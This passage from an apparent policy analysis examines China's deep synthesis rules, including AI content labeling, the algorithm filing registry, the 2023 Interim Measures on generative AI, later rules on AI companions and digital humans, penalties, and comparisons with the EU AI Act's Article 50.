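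According to OCPL's article, unlabeled AI videos still circulated on major platforms after several campaigns, and detection was unreliable, missing synthetic clips and flagging human work.

The closest available measure of how often labeling fails comes from outside China. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labeling 67%. YouTube labeled about half, TikTok a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. Chinese platforms are legally required to read metadata in a common format, so they ought to do better, but confirming this would require running the same test on Weibo and Douyin.

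It is even harder to tell whether labels change what viewers believe. Xinhua's February article cites a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University which found that users' skepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect. The article gives no sample size, survey question or comparison group. Skepticism might have risen even without labels, because people were seeing far more synthetic media. China produced over 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. More skepticism also has a downside if people start to doubt real footage. An experiment that randomly showed people the same clip with or without a label would provide much better evidence.

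The team also found that, in one cross-border investigation of AI-generated fake news, tracing responsibility using hidden labels took 12 hours instead of an average of 72. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the design of the metadata, which includes the names of the maker and the platform.

### Three weak points

Metadata is separate from the picture or sound, so a file can lose it through ordinary handling or deliberate removal. A digital watermark is part of the image or sound itself and would be harder to lose, but the Labeling Measures only encourage watermarks. According to the CAC's Q&A, watermarks in multimedia files and hidden marks in text are still technically difficult or may raise companies' costs. The regulators settled for a cheap label that every company could add, with reserve fields that leave room for something stronger.

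Open-weight models are a bigger gap because anyone can download and run one at home. Articles 16 and 17 place duties on providers, not on a person who makes a clip on their own computer for personal use. Regulators rely on the user's duty to declare the clip and the platform's detector to catch it when someone posts it. Xin and Wang (2026), in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?*, doubt that detectors can keep up, since the visual flaws they look for are disappearing as models improve. They favor labeling at the source and checks during distribution, backed by watermarks and cooperation between platforms. That would help with commercial tools but do little about models that never add a label.

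Labeling therefore depends a good deal on uploaders, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to declare synthetic content. The compulsory step before publishing will remind people who forget, but it won't stop people from lying. Platforms can at least change the incentives. The day after the February announcement, the social media app Xiaohongshu said it would limit the reach of AI content whose creators had not labeled it, according to Dou (2026), in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*. This threat works only if the platform can detect AI content that uploaders don't declare.

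### How does the EU's Article 50 compare?

Article 50 of the EU AI Act also combines machine-readable marks with visible disclosure, and its duties took effect in August 2026, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark output so that machines can detect it. Professional users must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) finds the same uncertainty about minor edits, such as color correction, that Article 17 creates in China. The main difference is who must act. Article 50 exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, while China requires anyone who posts synthetic content to declare it. China also makes every content platform check for labels.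 The EU covers platforms in a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which treats prominent marking as one way for the very largest platforms to reduce risks. The EU asks for more than China on watermarks, and the March 2026 draft of its code of practice called for both an imperceptible watermark and signed metadata.

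## How did the Provisions become a base for China's generative AI rules?

The duties described so far mostly concern individual clips and the people who make them. The Provisions also require many companies to register their algorithms with the CAC, and the later generative AI rules adopted that requirement almost unchanged.

### Who has to file an algorithm?

The registry is slightly older than the Provisions. The CAC and three other agencies created it in their rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what appears in a news feed or search results. Those rules took effect in March 2022, and Article 19 of the Provisions extended the registry to deep synthesis.

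The filing article's first paragraph applies to providers with "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilization". The CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments use the same test, which covers forums, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could move people to act together. An app that lets people share cloned voices would probably meet the test, while a photo restoration tool with no sharing function might not. The filing article in the January 2022 draft, as DigiChina translates it, had no such test and would have required every provider to file within ten working days of starting its service.

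The second paragraph extends filing to technical supporters, such as the firm that rents Parrot its voice model. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) summarizes this as a duty to "comply with these procedures", but the official Chinese text is looser. Providers file "in accordance with" (按照) the recommendation rules, whereas supporters file "by reference to" (参照) the paragraph on providers, which leaves room for adaptation. It is unclear whether the public opinion test also applies to supporters. It is a poor fit for a firm that only rents out a model, since that firm has no forum and perhaps no app. In practice the CAC makes no distinction between providers and supporters. Its July 2026 notice, reproduced in Jiemian News' *国家网信办发布第十八批深度合成服务算法备案信息* (2026), urges all of them that have not completed the filing procedures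 to apply soon.

The required information is fairly basic: the algorithm's name and type, the form of the service, where the company uses it and a self-assessment of its security. Sheehan found from screenshots in the registry's user manual that the CAC asks for more. Companies must list the open-source and self-built datasets they used to train the algorithm, and say whether its input data contains biometric features or identity information. The public sees much less, mainly a short, nontechnical description of how the algorithm works. The CAC keeps the rest private because of trade secret concerns.

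More disclosure doesn't guarantee that regulators understand more. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. Sheehan also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a meeting at which CAC officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details", so ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors.

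The idea of a registry may have had two sources. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, when a student died after a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Later, when the CAC was consulting experts on the recommendation rules, one of them pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms. Sheehan finds this ironic, because New York's directory covers software used by the city's own agencies and helps citizens watch their government, while China's covers private companies and gives more information to the state than to citizens.

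Once a company has filed, Article 19 requires it to display its filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public entry. Article 13 requires app stores and other platforms that distribute apps to check a deep synthesis app's security assessment and filing, and to act if the app breaks the rules, for example by refusing to list it or by removing it. These checks are a way to police small developers with little effort, since they may never hear from the CAC but need a store to reach customers. The checks do less about tools that run on an ordinary website.

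### From filing to something like a license

A filing in China normally just informs the government of what a company is doing. Under the recommendation rules, a company files within ten working days after its service starts, which makes sense only if it doesn't need permission to launch.

According to Sheehan, as generative AI applications multiplied in 2023, regulators began withholding official acceptance of filings until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough for release. This process began as informal exchanges with companies. That October, a Chinese standards body published draft tests for models, which no article of the Provisions mentions. Each training dataset had to contain less than 4% objectionable content, and over 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts, including those on politics and ideology, had to be acceptable.

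The press has picked up the change. When the CAC published a batch of 487 algorithms in August 2024, the *South China Morning Post* ran Feng's report, *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*, and described the lists as whitelists. The word "approves" overstates Article 19, which requires only a filing. Sheehan's evidence also concerns generative models, and regulators may well examine a face-swapping filter less closely. But if the CAC won't accept a company's filing for a new chatbot, the effect is much the same as being refused a license.

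### Why did ChatGPT lead to new rules?

Although the Provisions already covered chatbots, the CAC published a draft of new rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

In his 2023 paper, Sheehan explains that officials found the Provisions insufficient because their drafters had worried mainly about deepfakes. A label helps with a fake video, since the main danger is that viewers take it for real. It does much less when a chatbot gives a wrong or politically unwelcome answer to someone who already knows it's a machine. The Provisions also contained few rules on what goes into a model, and they applied only to services provided over the internet, not to systems that work offline.

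The April draft would have required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and the truth and accuracy of their output. No provider could guarantee that for a model trained on text from millions of websites. Companies and scholars objected, and the CAC and six other bodies issued a milder final version, the Interim Measures, on 10 July. The measures have been in force since 15 August 2023.

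| | Provisions | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Online services that generate or edit content | Services that offer generated content to the public in China |
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt if not offered to the public |
| Suppliers of models | A separate role, technical supporter | "Provider" includes firms that offer the service through an API |
| Training data | Keep it secure; follow personal information rules | Also use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and work to improve quality |
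| Labels | Articles 16 and 17 | Follow the Provisions |
| Filing | Algorithm registry, under the public opinion test | Same registry, same test |

The official Chinese text of the Interim Measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), clearly borrows from the Provisions. Article 12 requires providers to label images, video and other output "in accordance with" the Provisions, and adds no labeling rules of its own. Article 17 repeats the public opinion test and requires companies whose services meet it to carry out a security assessment and file with the algorithm registry. Article 20 of the Provisions already required providers to assess new products and functions that met the test.

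The Interim Measures add most on training data. Companies need a person's consent or another legal basis to use personal information in it, and those that hire people to label data must give them clear rules and check samples of their work. Regulators can demand an account of where the data came from and how much there is. Article 11 also gives users some protection from providers, which may not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user, or unlawfully give those inputs to others. These limits are useful to someone like Li, who has typed another person's name into Parrot and uploaded her voice.

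The softening comes mostly from changes to the verbs. A provider must now "take effective measures" to improve the accuracy of its data and output, so a chatbot's mistake doesn't automatically put its provider in breach. The exemption for research and internal use also lets a laboratory train and test a model without complying with the Interim Measures until it offers a service to the public.

Under the Interim Measures, the firm that rents Parrot its voice model could count as a provider, and not just a technical supporter, if it supplies the service through a programming interface (API). It would then share responsibility for labels and illegal content, which the Provisions leave to Parrot. This depends on whether a firm whose only customers are other businesses offers its service "to the public", which the Interim Measures don't make clear.

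### Two filings that are easy to confuse

Chinese companies now deal with two similarly named filings. **Algorithm filing**, required by Article 19 of the Provisions, records a particular algorithm. **Generative AI service filing** records a whole service, such as a chatbot, and the CAC bases it on the Interim Measures. But the measures mention only algorithm filing. Service filing presumably grew out of the security assessment in Article 17 of the measures.

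A company whose product calls someone else's filed model through an API follows a lighter procedure, registering its application with the local branch of the CAC. If Parrot's supplier has filed its voice model as a generative AI service, Parrot can register locally. This registration is separate from the algorithm filing under Article 19.

China had 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered applications at 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies therefore filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The number of registered applications more than doubled over the same ten months, which suggests that much of the growth is in products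 built on other firms' models.

Algorithms are harder to count because the CAC publishes them in batches. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* records a new batch about every two months from March 2025 to January 2026. The eighteenth came out on 17 July 2026, in a notice that gave neither the size of the batch nor a running total. Multiplying the seventh batch's 487 entries by eighteen would probably give too high a figure, because that batch was the second largest up to that point, according to Feng.

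Since 9 November 2026, companies have used one website for both procedures. The CAC's notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), announced a combined system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain, and closed the old algorithm registry's site. The notice did not change companies' duties, but some companies may no longer have to enter the same information twice.

### Companions, digital humans and an AI law

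Later rules have applied the same tools to narrower products. The rules on human-like interactive services, in effect since mid-July 2026, cover AI companions and other products that offer sustained emotional interaction. They exclude ordinary customer service bots and work assistants, as Han Kun Law Offices' overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains. Providers must remind users that they are talking to an AI, which extends labeling from content to a relationship. They must also assess security when they launch a service or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, thresholds that are much easier to apply than "capacity for social mobilization".

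Other duties have no precedent in the Provisions, which were written to regulate synthetic media and did not address users' emotional attachment to chatbots. Providers may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors, and they must step in when a user threatens suicide, including by contacting a guardian or emergency contact.

The April 2026 draft on digital humans is closer to the original subject. It covers virtual presenters, AI actors and virtual idols, and it would tighten two of the older rules. A notice containing the words "digital human" (数字人) would have to stay on screen throughout, whereas the labeling standard requires two seconds at the start of a video. If a real person withdrew consent, the digital human would have to be removed. This would be a large improvement for someone like Chen, since the Provisions don't cover what happens if she withdraws consent. These rules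 were still a proposal when Han Kun described them on 21 April.

A general AI law has moved more slowly. The State Council said in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft that year. On 31 July 2026, a spokesman for the state planning agency was still promising to speed up the law, according to the industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Meanwhile, the Provisions remain in use. The CAC quoted Article 19 in its 2022 wording in a July 2026 notice on algorithm filing, and deep synthesis has its own place in the November filing system.

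### What happens to a company that breaks the rules?

Article 22 of the Provisions leaves penalties to other laws and administrative regulations. It sets no fines of its own and says only that violations with serious consequences call for heavier penalties.

The January 2022 draft had tougher penalties. If a company broke rules such as those on labels or content review, and no law or administrative regulation covered the breach, regulators could have issued a warning and ordered the company to suspend the business until it had fixed the problem. If it refused, or if the case was serious, they could have fined it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. For failure to file, the draft referred to departmental rules as well as laws, so the penalties in the recommendation rules would have applied. The final text mentions only laws and administrative regulations, so it is doubtful whether those penalties apply.

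The Interim Measures partly fill this gap for generative AI. Like the Provisions, they set no fines, but if no statute sets a penalty, Article 21 lets regulators warn or publicly criticize a provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service.

The Cybersecurity Law allows larger fines. Its amended version, which took effect on 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine for a network operator that fails to deal with prohibited information from 500,000 yuan to 10 million in the gravest cases. The higher fine matters most to providers that let banned content through. A harmless picture without a label is not prohibited information, and neither is an unfiled algorithm, so the 10 million yuan maximum is a poor guide to the penalty for failing to label or file. The amended law also added an article on AI, which promises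 state support for research and better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision.

Companies may worry more about restrictions on their services than about fines. Under Article 21 of the Provisions, regulators who find a relatively large security risk can make a service stop updating information or registering new users until it fixes the problem. For a popular app, a month without new users would cost far more than the draft's 100,000 yuan fine.

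### The 2026 campaign

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. It published results for the first phase on 6 July, according to Merits & Tree. *Qilu Evening News* reported on 2 September 2026 that in the second phase the CAC acted against accounts that had posted synthetic scenes of pregnant or fighting minors and mass-produced "toxic animations".

The campaign's best-known figure, the 5.61 million removals that Xinhua reported in September, covers content, not products that regulators or app stores removed for lacking a filing or a security assessment. The number of products removed for those reasons would show whether Articles 13 and 19 work. The growth in filings is better evidence, though indirect, because hundreds of companies a year would be unlikely to go through the procedure if they thought they could safely ignore it.

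The Provisions required labels first, but GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) does not list them among the rules that the CAC cited against the three ByteDance services in April.

### A foundation, or a deepfake rule soon overtaken?

Sheehan takes the first view, arguing that the Provisions and the recommendation rules together laid the foundations for what followed. In his 2023 paper, he compares the algorithm registry to "regulatory scaffolding" that makes each new rule easier to build. The cross-references support his view, since without the Provisions, Article 12 of the Interim Measures would refer to nothing and the Labeling Measures would lack the list of services that need a visible label.

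Much of the evidence for the second view comes from the same papers. Within months, the CAC decided that the Provisions were inadequate for chatbots and wrote new rules for almost the same set of applications. The rules on how models are trained and what they may generate date mainly from 2023. Even the registry, which Sheehan considers the most consequential feature of the early rules, came from the recommendation rules. The Provisions added a category to it and extended it to technical supporters.

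The Provisions are therefore a foundation for the labeling rules, but calling them a foundation for the rest overstates their role. Later rules made the labeling requirements more exact and kept their basic scheme. On model safety, the Provisions supplied little more than a filing procedure. They still cover tools that only edit content, which the Interim Measures don't, and they alone require a provider to remind Li that he needs Chen's consent.
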